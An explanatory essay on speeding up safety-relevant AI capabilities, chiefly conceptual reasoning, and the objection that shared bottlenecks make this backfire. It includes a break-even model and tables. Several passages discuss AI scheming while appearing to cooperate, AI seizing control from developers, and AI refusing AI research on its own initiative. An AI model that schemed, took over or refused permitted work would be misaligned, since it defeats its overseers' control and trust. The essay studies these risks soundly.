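# Does speeding up safety-relevant AI capabilities make AI safer? Differential acceleration and shared bottlenecks

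## What are differential acceleration and the shared-bottleneck argument?

Differential acceleration means speeding up a protective technology or ability relative to dangerous ones. For AI, it means making systems good at work that reduces AI risks before they become good at the things that create those risks. Some safety researchers want to do this now. Others make the shared-bottleneck argument, which holds that this will backfire or achieve nothing because the same missing skills and scarce resources limit both safety research and AI progress in general.

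Much of the dispute is about one ability, conceptual reasoning. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reasoning about questions where evidence is thin, nobody can practically verify the answer, and people have to rely mostly on argument. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line, but no experiment today can settle whether a proposed method for controlling a very capable AI will still work on a system much smarter than any that exists. People have to argue it out, and some argue much better than others.

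Cooper and colleagues, at the safety organisation Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic, built three tests of this ability. In the test that counts most, a model rates how well 1,461 arguments counter the positions they attack, and it scores higher the closer its ratings are to those of human experts. The other two test whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent, and how well it handles decision puzzles involving predictions or copies of itself. In August 2026 the best model scored 73.6 on the combined scale, where the realistic ceiling is about 91. Scores had risen at a steady rate since late 2024.

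Suppose a developer closes the gap. An AI with this skill could find a flaw in a plan for controlling AI before anyone relied on the plan. It could also tell a team that builds AI which of its twenty ideas deserves a month of expensive experiments. An ability like this is a safety-relevant capability, which means it is unusually useful for reducing risks from AI and usually useful for other things too. General progress is the advance of AI abilities as a whole, including the ability to do AI research. Spillover is any speedup of general progress that results from a speedup aimed at safety.

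An ability can also cause trouble by making an AI with bad aims more dangerous. The textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of a language model whose greater capability helps it avoid harmful answers but may also make it better at deceiving people. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) goes much further. It argues that today's AIs are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming against their developers. The shared-bottleneck argument is separate from this objection, because it would apply even if every AI meant well.

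### How AI systems get better

A model gets most of its abilities from training. A computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts human writing well, then adjusts them further so that it does well on tasks someone can grade. This takes compute, which is processing time on specialised chips. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, and a finished model uses a little more each time it answers a customer's question.

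Elicitation means getting better work out of an existing model, for instance by telling it to reason step by step before answering.

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to find out when they don't. In one branch, researchers set up small situations where a real model misbehaves and then see which remedies work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) compares this approach to biologists' use of fruit flies.

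AI-automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, code and test the next AI system. If each generation helps build a better one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing it. In the autumn METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) recounts this finding along with the sceptics' reply that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster. Because the finding covers only well-specified tasks, it doesn't show how fast conceptual reasoning is improving.

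### From besieged cities to AI

The idea that people can make themselves safer by choosing what to develop first is very old. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds an early version among the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, in the hope of making aggressive war impractical.

The modern term, differential technological development, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). It means holding back dangerous technologies while hurrying helpful ones into use, above all those that protect people against other technologies. Differential acceleration is the speeding-up half of this proposal. In biology, the full proposal would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom proposed this because bans are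 weak. If a technology promises large profits, somebody will probably build it, and with something like a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere, one breach of the ban would be enough for disaster. But people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive.

Bostrom counted a development that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it. According to the shared-bottleneck argument, an equal boost is a loss if it leaves less time for important work that AI can't speed up. If AI gets better at safety research and general research in equal measure, the balance between them stays the same, but both advance sooner. Legislatures still need months or years to pass a law, and a new inspection agency still has to hire and train its inspectors.

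The 2002 paper also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to accelerate. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help with other dangers. Superintelligence would shorten the period between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences against them, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Few people who now favour differential acceleration in AI would make this argument, since AI is the danger that concerns them, but they still try to work out which order of arrival would leave the world unprotected for the shortest time.

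Two decades later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recast the idea as a tool for innovation policy in general. They remarked that it had until then circulated widely but within a limited community. Their model case is climate change, where people have advanced low-emission technologies to curb the harm from older ones. They recommend advancing defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A vaccine defends against a pathogen, a pressure valve makes the boiler itself safer, and a wind turbine replaces a coal plant.

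The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues judge that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), renames the idea and emphasizes how technologies in a portfolio interact. That framing suits vaccines and bioweapons, which are separate products even where the underlying biology overlaps. Conceptual reasoning is harder to classify because it belongs among both the things to advance and the things to delay.

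Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to AI in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They want tools for forecasting, negotiation and automated safety research to be developed sooner, because they think even a small speedup could make a protective capability arrive before the danger it addresses. Among dangerous capabilities, Forethought has since listed language models that can explain how to make bioweapons.

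A companion piece, Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), calls the wider field differential AI development and divides it in two ways. The first separates applications, the uses people put AI to, from paradigms, the ways they build it. A negotiation assistant is an application. A developer chooses a paradigm when they build an agent out of a language model and surrounding software, which lets people see more of what goes on, instead of training the whole agent end to end. The second separates speeding up the safer applications and paradigms from slowing down the riskier ones.

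Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt focus mainly on speeding up helpful applications. Anyone can start doing this without waiting for others, and few people will object. Slowing things down meets more resistance, and if one company holds back, another may do the work instead.

They concede that the line between applications and paradigms is blurry, since an application of one generation can become the foundation of the next. Conceptual reasoning is hard to classify because it is an ability inside the model that many applications would draw on. Spillover is therefore a more serious worry here than with negotiation software, which Forethought considers peripheral to core AI progress.

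### Three things that people call a shared bottleneck

A bottleneck is whatever limits the output of a whole process. In this dispute the word can mean a missing skill, a scarce resource or a slow later stage of work, and these have quite different effects.

A shared ability is a skill whose absence holds back both safety research and general AI research. Developing that skill to help safety research can therefore speed up general AI research too. The leading candidate is sound judgement on messy questions that have no answer key.

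A shared input is a scarce resource that the two kinds of research compete for. Suppose a bakery has one oven for bread and cakes. If the bread baker learns to knead twice as fast, the shop still sells no more bread unless bread also gets more oven time, and the owner may prefer to give that time to cakes because they earn more. In AI research, the shared input is compute, and it can also be data or skilled people.

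A remaining bottleneck is the stage of work that limits the whole process after another stage speeds up. If an airport doubles its check-in desks but adds no security scanners, passengers only reach the security queue sooner. Safety research could have the same problem. If AI systems produced ten times as many proposals for controlling AI but people checked them no faster, the main result would be more unchecked proposals.

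When safety research and general AI research rely on the same ability, improving it for safety also speeds up general research. A scarce input or a slow later stage can cancel the speedup, which is called absorption, or make it larger for one kind of research than the other. Suppose an automatic test can confirm an idea for making AI stronger within a day, while an idea for making AI safer needs three months of human review. Better reasoning then speeds up general research far more, even though it helps both kinds of researcher equally while they are thinking.

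Critics who object to both spillover and absorption therefore need to explain how the two objections fit together. If a shortage of compute absorbed the whole gain in both safety and general research, differential acceleration would waste money but do little other harm. Safety would suffer if the shortage absorbed most of the gain in safety research but not in general research. But general research might depend more heavily on scarce compute than safety research does, in which case absorption would favour differential acceleration.

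### The argument step by step

The shared-bottleneck argument is easier to judge once its premises stand apart, because different evidence bears on each.

1. Safety research and general AI research lack some of the same abilities. A developer who improves one of these for the sake of safety also improves it for general research, or produces a method that others can put to that use. This premise fails if developers can improve one ability without improving the others.
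2. Faster general progress costs some protection, because it leaves less time for calendar-bound work such as campaigning for a pause in AI development or building technology to verify how much compute a rival is using. The size of that cost sets how much safety must gain to make up for it.
3. Safety research cannot turn its whole share of the speedup into protection, because it competes with general research for scarce inputs. The evidence to look for is whether scarce compute limits safety research more than general research, what models of a shared compute budget show, and whether data and feedback favour general research.
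4. The ability would have arrived in time anyway, either because larger models pick it up or because AI companies want it for their own reasons. This turns on whether the same progress would have happened without the special effort.
5. A lack of capability is not the main thing that holds safety research back. The hope behind much of this work is a handover, the point at which people let AI systems do and direct most safety research without checking each result. People would need good grounds for trusting those systems first, and an AI can be brilliant at research without being trustworthy. The premise is wrong if missing capability is, after all, the tighter limit.

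The conclusion is that speeding up safety-relevant capabilities makes AI only a little safer while also speeding up AI progress in general, and that the same effort would do more good elsewhere, such as in alignment research itself.

Critics generally offer this conclusion as a judgement about odds. They say differential acceleration is a worse bet than the alternatives, not that it is certain to do harm.

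Spillover alone doesn't establish the conclusion, though. A supporter of acceleration can grant the first two premises and reply that the gain to safety is bigger than the cost. Forethought takes roughly this position on applications that would noticeably speed up AI. It recommends weighing the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would have been if AI as a whole had come later. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect that some tools will be worth the speedup, however bad someone thinks faster AI progress is. The last three premises are meant to block this reply by showing that the gain is smaller. Whether differential acceleration makes AI safer in a given case therefore depends on all five premises together.

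The fourth premise is awkward for critics to rely on because it reduces the harm as well as the benefit. If AI companies are about to develop good conceptual reasoning anyway, outsiders who develop it slightly earlier add little to safety, but they also speed up general progress very little.

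## Why do some researchers want to speed up these capabilities?

Supporters of acceleration expect AI to do most of the safety work eventually. Cooper and colleagues argue that once models can do this work as well as human experts, they might produce far more of it than people do unaided. A great deal then depends on whether this happens before AI becomes able to do serious damage. Suppose AI will be able to seize control from its developers in 24 months, and to run a whole safety research programme in 27. Bringing the programme forward by four months would let it start before AI could seize control, even if spillover also brought that danger two weeks closer.

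Several proposals rest on this reasoning. They differ in which ability they would speed up and in what people would then do with it.

### Handing safety work over to AI

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, makes the most detailed case for speeding up these capabilities. It deals mainly with a rushed developer that has rivals close behind and too few people to check what the AI produces. The developer would hand nearly everything over to AI systems: building the next generation of AI and making it safe, dealing with outside dangers such as a reckless competitor, and deciding on strategy. People would keep the power to correct the AI or shut it down, and still make the long-run decisions about how the world should be governed.

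Greenblatt and Stastny think a rushed handover would be hugely risky, and they would much rather buy more time. If nobody can buy time, they think a rushed handover is probably the best option left.

A handover would go badly if the AI were scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly leave that problem for separate work. A handover could also fail because a well-meaning AI had poor judgement. For example, it might write excellent code but never notice that its whole research plan rests on a confused idea.

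Greenblatt and Stastny therefore describe the mix of strengths the AI would need, which they call its capability profile. Besides having general ability and skill at AI research, the AI should reason well about messy conceptual questions, anticipate safety problems, and make good strategic decisions where feedback is poor or absent. They suggest aiming for the level of top human experts. They think this level is probably good enough, even though those experts disagree strongly about AI risk. In their view, the weaker judgement of some reasonable experts might make the work several times slower, but it would usually still succeed.

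They can settle for human-level judgement because the first AI doesn't have to solve everything. If its aims and judgement are good enough, it can improve both in its successor, which can do the same for the next AI. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this can happen, though they don't know how good the first AI would have to be. Given a good start and perhaps a month of lead time, they tentatively put the chance of managing the risks above 90%.

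Their aim is to bring forward the point when AI can do all the safety work, relative to the points when it reaches more dangerous milestones. They see three benefits:

- AI might otherwise become able to take over before it could do all the safety work, because a takeover may not require every skill that safety research does. They think this is unlikely but possible.
- People could hand over to a weaker model. If one missing skill forces everyone to wait for a much more capable system, that system is more likely to have dangerous aims that nobody has noticed.
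- The AI would have more time to work before other dangers arrived. It would also work faster if no single weakness held it back.

Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research would like these benefits without bringing the dangerous milestones closer, but concede that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable". They therefore favour narrow improvements, for example in philosophical skill. Making AI more useful in general would clearly speed up AI progress, so they would consider it only at a late stage, and only if nothing else could remove the obstacle. They are more open to AI that is exceptionally strong in one area. If a safety method relied on one branch of mathematics, an AI far better than any human at proofs in that branch could speed up the safety work a lot without adding as much risk.

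Their training methods are fairly ordinary. Developers could train a model on tasks that require good judgement but are easy to score, such as forecasting or games in which the player doesn't know exactly how the world works. They could pay experts to produce examples and feedback. They could also test which kinds of practice improve the skill they want, and then do much more of those.

The plan depends on a gap between an AI that can do safety work and one that is dangerously powerful, and Greenblatt and Stastny aren't sure the gap exists. Top researchers can learn a lot from very little evidence. An AI that learned as efficiently could also study far more material than any person could in a lifetime, and it might quickly become superhuman at most things. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that AI can do the safety work without learning this efficiently, because it can use more data and has other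 strengths. If they are wrong, the safety-relevant capability and the danger would arrive more or less together, so speeding up one would speed up the other.

### The arithmetic of an early handover

In 2026, a supporter of the plan worked out rough numbers to explain why it calls for a handover to a relatively small model. The numbers are guesses, but they make the argument easier to check.

An AI company with decent intentions might have a lead of a few months when a reckless rival is three months from runaway self-improvement that needs no new chips. To deal with this safely, the company would need advances in machine learning and philosophy that would normally take human researchers 25 to 125 years. To finish in three months, it would have to work 100 to 500 times faster than usual.

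AI could provide this speed in several ways. It might think 50 times faster than a person. Replacing 1,000 human researchers with 100,000 AI workers might add another factor of 10 to 20, which is much less than 100 because extra workers get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. Working around the clock might add a factor of three. Together, these factors multiply to between 1,500 and 3,000, well above the 500 that the hardest case requires. Elsewhere Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that AI might run more than 30 times faster than people, and even at 30 the total would be at least 900. The total would be lower if the AI workers had to wait for experiments or computing power.

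Human checking would use up most of this margin. To check a long piece of conceptual research, people have to read it, learn the new ideas and build their own intuitions, which can take about as long as doing the research. Better methods might help, such as having AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. If these methods let people supervise work at ten times the normal speed, in three months the company would get two and a half years' worth of research, which is a tenth of what it needs in the easiest case.

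So the company has to stop checking each result, and it then matters enormously whether the AI is scheming. Supporters of an early handover expect more capable models to be more likely to scheme, and more dangerous if they do. They conclude that the company should use the weakest model that can do the job.

But a model that is too weak can't do the job. A company can't make up for poor conceptual reasoning by dividing the work among many mediocre AI systems, because philosophical problems can't be easily split into small pieces. It has to train a bigger model instead. Training takes time, which leaves less time for the work, so the company may need an even bigger model.

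A boost to conceptual reasoning is supposed to prevent this. Suppose that with today's training material, only a very large model reasons well enough for a handover, but with better material, a model half the size does too. The company can then stop training earlier and spend the months it saves on testing the model and on the safety work. Better reasoning might also make a model better at scheming, but the smaller model would have less of the other abilities that scheming requires than a large model that reasons equally well.

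Greenblatt and Stastny see little reason to wait for a smarter AI just because it would work faster. They say people will need at least a few months to prepare the handover anyway. After that, it matters little whether the AI works 20 or 500 times faster than a person, because even the slower AI gets through a lot of work in a short time. It can also spend some of that time working out whether to build a more capable successor.

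The benefit depends heavily on what the company does with the boost. If it keeps training until a fixed date, its model will be as large as it would have been without the boost but will reason better, making any bad aims more dangerous. If the company never hands the work over to AI, human checkers will still limit progress, so better reasoning will add more risk than useful research. Larger models also may not scheme more. They may learn from fewer examples, which people could then prepare more carefully, giving the model fewer bad habits.

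A company that hands over to a scheming AI after one month instead of six also loses five months in which governments might have acted or the rival might have had a setback. The case for an early handover is therefore strongest when the outside danger is close and very likely.

Greenblatt and Stastny worry that companies will make the opposite mistake. Handing over to a modestly capable AI sounds more frightening than building a stronger one under supervision, so a company may keep making its models more capable while putting off preparations for a handover.

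### AI that advises people to pause

Wei Dai hopes that better AI judgement could slow AI progress. Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) suggests making AI better at high-level strategy, so that it recognises when recursive self-improvement is too dangerous. It might then persuade people to pause AI development and help them arrange the pause. The AI could do this without knowing how to make a superintelligence safe, as long as it recognised that nobody yet knows how.

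Dai had wanted to improve AI's philosophical competence so that it could help people through the whole transition to advanced AI, but came to think this might be too hard. Strategy has some of the same difficulties, since real-world feedback is scarce and training depends on human judgement. But people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is than of what good philosophy is, and developers can start with smaller strategic problems that are easier to train on, then work up to larger ones.

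Dai doesn't want AI systems to refuse AI research on their own initiative. Developers would treat a refusal as a fault and could probably train the systems not to do it. Advice from the systems would leave the decision with people, and a global pause would bind more than one company.

Dai also warns that the approach could backfire. If AI systems at roughly human level already have bad aims, being better at strategy will help them take over. The proposal is therefore only for people who are relatively confident that near-human AI will be well-intentioned but worry about what comes after it.

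Readers raised two further doubts in the comments on the post. One pointed out that plenty of people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack a way to coordinate the world. If so, AI that merely agrees with them won't change much, although AI that is good at finding acceptable agreements might. Another reader feared that developers would successfully train their models to play down the risks. Redwood Research similarly worries that a company may ignore an AI's advice to slow down, or order it to carry on as fast as possible.

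Still, if Dai's idea worked, it would answer part of the shared-bottleneck argument, because a pause could add more time for passing laws and building institutions than the spillover had removed.

### Scoring arguments when nobody has the answer

Redwood Research and Anthropic are already working on conceptual reasoning, one of the abilities in Greenblatt and Stastny's profile. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an early announcement from the project, says the team wants AI assistants to become useful for conceptual safety research sooner, relative to their general abilities.

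The team has to measure conceptual reasoning before it can improve it, and Cooper and colleagues measure it by grading arguments instead of conclusions. Their main test uses expert-rated arguments against 560 short texts that each defend a position. Four to six people independently rated each argument in a subset of about 50, then spent seven or eight hours in total discussing them. The experts agreed with each other more than the models agreed with them, which suggests that the models can still improve. However, one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score may partly mean that a model has learned Cooper's preferences.

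The same material can also test how well a model argues. One model writes a new argument against a position, and another grades it after seeing how experts rated earlier ones. Cooper and colleagues find these automatic grades fairly accurate. A developer could try to use them as feedback in training, at the risk of producing a model that gets high grades without arguing well. A good test can speed up progress even if it isn't used in training. Forethought points out that AI developers tend to improve faster on whatever they can measure, partly because scores become targets.

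Redwood Research's *A basic case for accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities* argues that alignment research especially needs AI that is good at conceptual reasoning. The project's supporters accept that this work may also speed up general progress. But according to williawa, who quotes them in order to disagree, they expect it to speed up safety more than scheming, and they consider scheming a much more important downside than any effect on how soon powerful AI arrives.

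### Tools that help people decide and cooperate

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to speed up a wider range of tools, many of which would be useful even if nobody handed safety work over to AI. Forethought sorts the tools into three groups by what they help people do.

Epistemic tools help people understand what is happening and what might come next. A reliable forecasting system could warn a government about a new technology before it arrives. If the system had a good enough record, rival governments might trust the same forecast. Other epistemic tools would check facts or help people think through moral questions.

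Coordination tools help people reach agreements and keep them. Two countries might both be willing to slow down AI development, but each might fear that the other would cheat. An AI inspector could look at secret facilities and report only whether each side was keeping its promise. An automated negotiator could search through far more possible deals than a team of diplomats. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some of these tools could also help a small group take power or someone make credible threats.

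The tools in the remaining group target particular dangers. They include automated alignment research, stronger information security to stop thieves from copying powerful models, and screening of synthetic DNA orders to keep anyone from building a pandemic virus.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think tools with obvious commercial value might be brought forward by a few weeks or months, and tools that are harder to imagine or to make money from could be brought forward by many months or even years. They don't expect to bring any of these tools forward by decades.

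They suggest several ways to gain this time. People can collect the data that a tool will need, such as researchers' working notes or records of bad decisions. They can build software around existing models to get better results on a particular task. They can persuade whoever controls computing power to set some aside for protective uses. When the technology already works, they can make it easier to use and build trust in it, since even an excellent forecasting system won't help a government whose officials don't look at it.

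Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think roughly 30% of the people working to prevent existential catastrophes should already be focusing on speeding up these capabilities. They recommend this because they believe AI will soon do a large share of all important work, so directing that work well could achieve more than most people's own research.

### Restricting AI research while rewarding useful AI

All the proposals so far try to speed up protective abilities without requiring anyone to slow dangerous ones. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes doing both. Many plans for an international AI project would give it control over all the most advanced AI development. The author objects that this would block the most helpful abilities along with the most dangerous ones.

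Under the alternative, the project would have a monopoly only on training runs that use more than a set amount of compute and aim at AI that can either do a meaningful share of AI research or chip design, or produce something potentially catastrophic such as an engineered pathogen. AI research is the main target because automating it could make all other abilities advance extremely fast. Other companies could still build and profit from advanced AI for uses such as medicine.

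Governments would also pay for what the author calls "artificial wisdom", meaning AI that is good at forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, arranging agreements and teaching. They could offer grants or prizes, promise in advance to buy a system that reached a certain standard, or have the project build it. The author would like AI to become superhuman in these areas while it is still limited elsewhere, much as chess programs are superhuman only at chess.

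The author expects companies to resist this less than a complete ban. The author also expects countries outside the project to have less reason to race, because they would share in the benefits. Some of the abilities would be beneficial even if a rival had them. For example, if AI can help two hostile governments find a treaty that suits both, each government is better off when the other has that AI too.

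The plan would also weaken the objection about spillover. If inspectors can stop companies from automating AI research, a better forecasting system would speed up general progress much less. But someone has to decide which systems count as AI that does AI research. A reader asked how anyone could draw that line clearly, and conceptual reasoning would fall on both sides of it. The author also recognises that outsiders might train a permitted model further until it had a forbidden ability, but thinks the helpful abilities could be valuable enough to justify a little more risk from dangerous ones.

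### Why companies might neglect these abilities

These proposals all assume that the useful abilities would otherwise arrive later than they could. Supporters expect these abilities to be neglected mainly because they are hard to train and bring in little money.

The training problem arises because current methods work best with plentiful data and reliable feedback. Cooper and colleagues point to METR's finding in early 2026 that AI agents had much worse judgement than human experts, although they were exceptionally strong on problems where they could try many approaches and easily check their progress. A coding agent can run its program a thousand times and learn from each failure, but nobody can rerun the next ten years to check whether an AI's advice on regulation was good.

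Financial incentives push companies in the same direction. If a model writes broken code, customers complain within hours and may switch to a competitor. If it gives a subtly mistaken answer about how to control future AI, probably no customer will notice. Redwood Research expects companies to work hard on problems that quickly hurt their revenue and much less on judgement in areas with poor feedback. Companies may also train heavily on tasks that are easy to check and hope the skills carry over. If they carry over only weakly, AI might become far more capable than safety research requires before it is any good at safety research.

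A company may even have reasons to avoid developing this ability. An AI with excellent judgement might conclude that its developer has been reckless, and an honest one would say so, at least to the staff. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that a company would rather train its AI out of this honesty, or avoid giving it such good judgement.

They don't expect companies to neglect the problem completely. Many valuable jobs involve work that is fairly hard to check, so companies have some reason to solve the problem, and their solutions might also work for safety research. Greenblatt and Stastny expect ordinary commercial pressure to do a reasonable fraction of the work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also expect the market to supply most valuable tools eventually, but they argue that markets have gaps and need time. Supporters of acceleration can accept all of this if the delay is long enough for outsiders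 to shorten it by a useful amount.

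## How much must safety gain to make up for a faster general advance?

Supporters of acceleration can accept some spillover as long as safety gains more. How much more depends on what else people are doing to prepare. The simple algebraic model below illustrates why, but it is not an estimate.

### A break-even condition

Suppose AI will reach a dangerous milestone, such as being able to seize control from its developers, in T months. Until then, safety research adds r units of protection a month. Work limited by calendar time, such as passing laws and setting up inspection agencies, adds another c units a month. By the milestone, the world has T(r + c) units of protection.

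Now someone develops a new capability that multiplies the speed of safety research by a and the speed of general progress by b. The milestone arrives after T/b months. In each of those months safety research adds ar units, but calendar-bound work still adds only c, so the total is (T/b)(ar + c). This beats the old total only if ar + c is greater than b(r + c), which rearranges to:

a > b + (b − 1)c/r

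Safety research has to speed up by a factor of b just to get the same amount done in the shorter time. The extra term accounts for the calendar-bound work that no longer fits in that time, which research also has to replace.

If a milestone is 36 months away, and calendar-bound work and safety research each add one unit of preparation a month, preparation totals 72 units. If b is 1.2, the milestone arrives after 30 months and calendar-bound work supplies only 30 units. Safety research must then supply 42 units in 30 months to match the original total, so a must exceed 1.4 for preparation to increase. If a is only 1.2, research still produces its original 36 units, but the total falls to 66. If a is 1.5, the total rises to 75.

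In this example, safety research needs a speedup of 40% to make up for a general speedup of 20%. The table gives the break-even speedup of safety research for other cases.

| Speedup of general progress | No calendar-bound work | Calendar-bound work adds as much as research | Calendar-bound work adds three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
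| 50% | 50% | 100% | 200% |

If there is no spillover (b = 1), any gain to safety research helps. If safety research is the only preparation that matters (c = 0), it is enough for a to exceed b.

### Why people put in different numbers

Critics of acceleration argue that a shorter timeline leaves every other safety project less time, even an effort to raise money for a new alignment technique. In the example, each project loses a sixth of its time, which is a bit like losing one worker in six. The new capability may help some projects more than the lost time hurts them, but it does little for those that mainly need time.

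The ratio c/r compares protection, not money or staff. Someone who expects safety to come mostly from a treaty or a pause will put c well above r, and will require a very large gain from any capability that has spillover. The rushed developer in Greenblatt and Stastny's plan has perhaps a few months left. Few laws will pass in that time, so c is close to zero and the required gain is much smaller. People who agree about what a new capability does can therefore disagree about whether to build it.

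The model's terms also fit the comparison Forethought recommends, between having a tool earlier and having a better-prepared world. At the break-even point in the example, the new capability adds 0.4 units a month for 30 months, or 12 units. The world loses six months in which it would have gained two units a month, which is also 12 units.

For tools such as automated negotiators, Forethought expects b to be very close to 1. Excitement about the tools might attract investment and speed up AI, but the projects might also draw talented people away from other AI work and slow it down. If the loss of talent has the larger effect, b is below 1 and the tool also slows general AI progress. Forethought also expects that going without useful applications will do more harm as AI does more of the world's important work.

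### A better ratio can still be a loss

An older test for safety research is based only on the balance between safety and general ability. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) asked safety researchers to show that their methods improve the safety-capabilities ratio. A researcher would measure how much a method improves a safety score and check whether it also improves general ability.

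Their worked example was anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice when an input is unlike anything it has seen before. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by building a better classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika didn't count that gain as safety progress, because it would have happened anyway. They showed that other methods improve detection without making the classifier much more accurate.

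They compared models' scores rather than research speeds, but the idea carries over easily. A new capability would pass a ratio test whenever a is greater than b. This matches the break-even condition only if calendar-bound work adds nothing or there is no spillover. In the 36-month example, a capability with a = 1.3 and b = 1.2 passes the ratio test but cuts preparation from 72 units to 69.

The ratio can also rank projects in the wrong order. Suppose one project speeds up safety research by 10% without speeding up general progress. Its ratio is 1.10, and preparation rises to about 76. A second project speeds up safety research by 50% and general progress by 30%. Its ratio is higher, at about 1.15, but preparation falls to about 69 because the milestone now arrives in under 28 months.

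Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that cautious researchers follow a stricter rule and avoid improving general capabilities at all. In this model, researchers who follow that rule never take on a project that reduces preparation, but they also turn down some very good ones. For example, they would turn down a capability that doubled the speed of safety research and sped up general progress by 10%, even though it would raise preparation from 72 to 98.

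They also considered the objection that some long-term safety problems can't be studied until AI reasons better. They replied that there were already plenty of neglected safety problems to work on, and that safety researchers could let the rest of the field improve AI reasoning and use the improvements when they arrived. In 2022 people did nearly all safety research, so better AI reasoning could raise *a* only slightly. Supporters of acceleration today expect AI to do most of this research, which would make *a* much larger.

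### Some preparation is useless until it is finished

The model adds all kinds of preparation together, so enough extra research can always make up for a missing law. Real preparation often doesn't work like this, because some measures, such as treaties, protect nobody until they are complete.

Suppose a system for verifying compute takes 32 months to build, no matter how capable AI is. If the milestone is 36 months away, the system is ready four months early. With b at 1.2, the milestone arrives in 30 months, so the system is two months late. If people can't control AI without this system, no value of a is large enough to make up for the delay.

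A threshold can also make acceleration worthwhile. Suppose instead that a safe handover needs 40 units of safety research, and that researchers would finish only 36 in time at the old speed. With a = 1.35 and b = 1.2, they finish 40.5. Total preparation falls slightly, to 70.5, but the handover becomes safe. Supporters often have something like this in mind when they talk about getting one ability before another.

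One critic of these trades uses a toy example with a harsher threshold, in which aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four lines of thought that take 25 years each, however many people join in. If the AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal because those four lines can't be finished in time, even if the speedup supplies all 900 of the other person-years.

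The critic thinks work that needs new theories or concepts is the most likely to be slow in this way. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation of researchers who can see past the old ideas. But the 25-year figure is based on people doing the thinking. An AI with excellent conceptual reasoning might work through a long chain of ideas far faster. If so, even slow theoretical work belongs under r. If the AI can only help with the pieces that people could already divide up, the slow work behaves like c, and safety must gain more to justify acceleration.

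### Gains that fade

The model also assumes that the boost lasts until the milestone, but Forethought gives several reasons why it might not. Companies may catch up because the application is profitable, or better AI may make the same work easy to repeat. New systems can make old tools irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

If both speedups disappear after a year, the break-even point stays the same, but the possible gain or loss is smaller. In the example, the milestone arrives after 33.6 months, and *a* must still exceed 1.4 during that year.

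The two speedups can fade at different times, which is dangerous if the safety speedup fades first. Suppose safety researchers build a tool that stops working with new models after a year, but companies keep using a training method they learned from it. General progress stays 20% faster for the whole 30 months, while safety research is faster for only 12, so a must exceed 2 during those 12 months. If instead the general speedup fades after a year and the safety gain lasts, a need only exceed about 1.14.

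Forethought thinks a boost that fades quickly can still be vital if it comes at a crucial time. A month of excellent AI advice during a crisis may be worth more than a year of it beforehand. The model doesn't account for this because it gives every month the same weight.

### Waiting has its own risks

The calculation so far assumes that a later milestone only gives people more time to prepare. But while they wait, people also face pandemics, wars and other dangers that advanced AI might help with. If each month of waiting removes d units of protection, c in the break-even condition becomes c − d. If d is half a unit in the example, a only has to exceed 1.3.

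Open Philanthropy's *Differential technological development*, an early analysis by a grant-making organisation, tried to quantify this trade-off. It started from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, in which the median participant gave humanity a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. The model spread the other 14 points of risk evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe advanced AI would end that risk.

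Getting AI five years sooner would then avoid about 0.8 points of other risk. The haste would outweigh this benefit only if it raised the risk from AI by more than 16%, from 5 points to above about 5.8. If 20 more years of research would halve the AI risk, each year of preparation would remove an average of 0.125 points, slightly less than the 0.16 points of other risk that a year of waiting would add.

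The safety gain needed depends heavily on how dangerous AI is compared with everything else. If AI poses ten times as much risk as all other dangers combined, a 0.6% rise in AI risk cancels the benefit of AI arriving five years sooner. People who see AI as the main threat therefore have little reason to speed it up because of the other dangers. Open Philanthropy didn't estimate how much speeding up AI would raise AI risk, and concluded that the overall effect was unclear.

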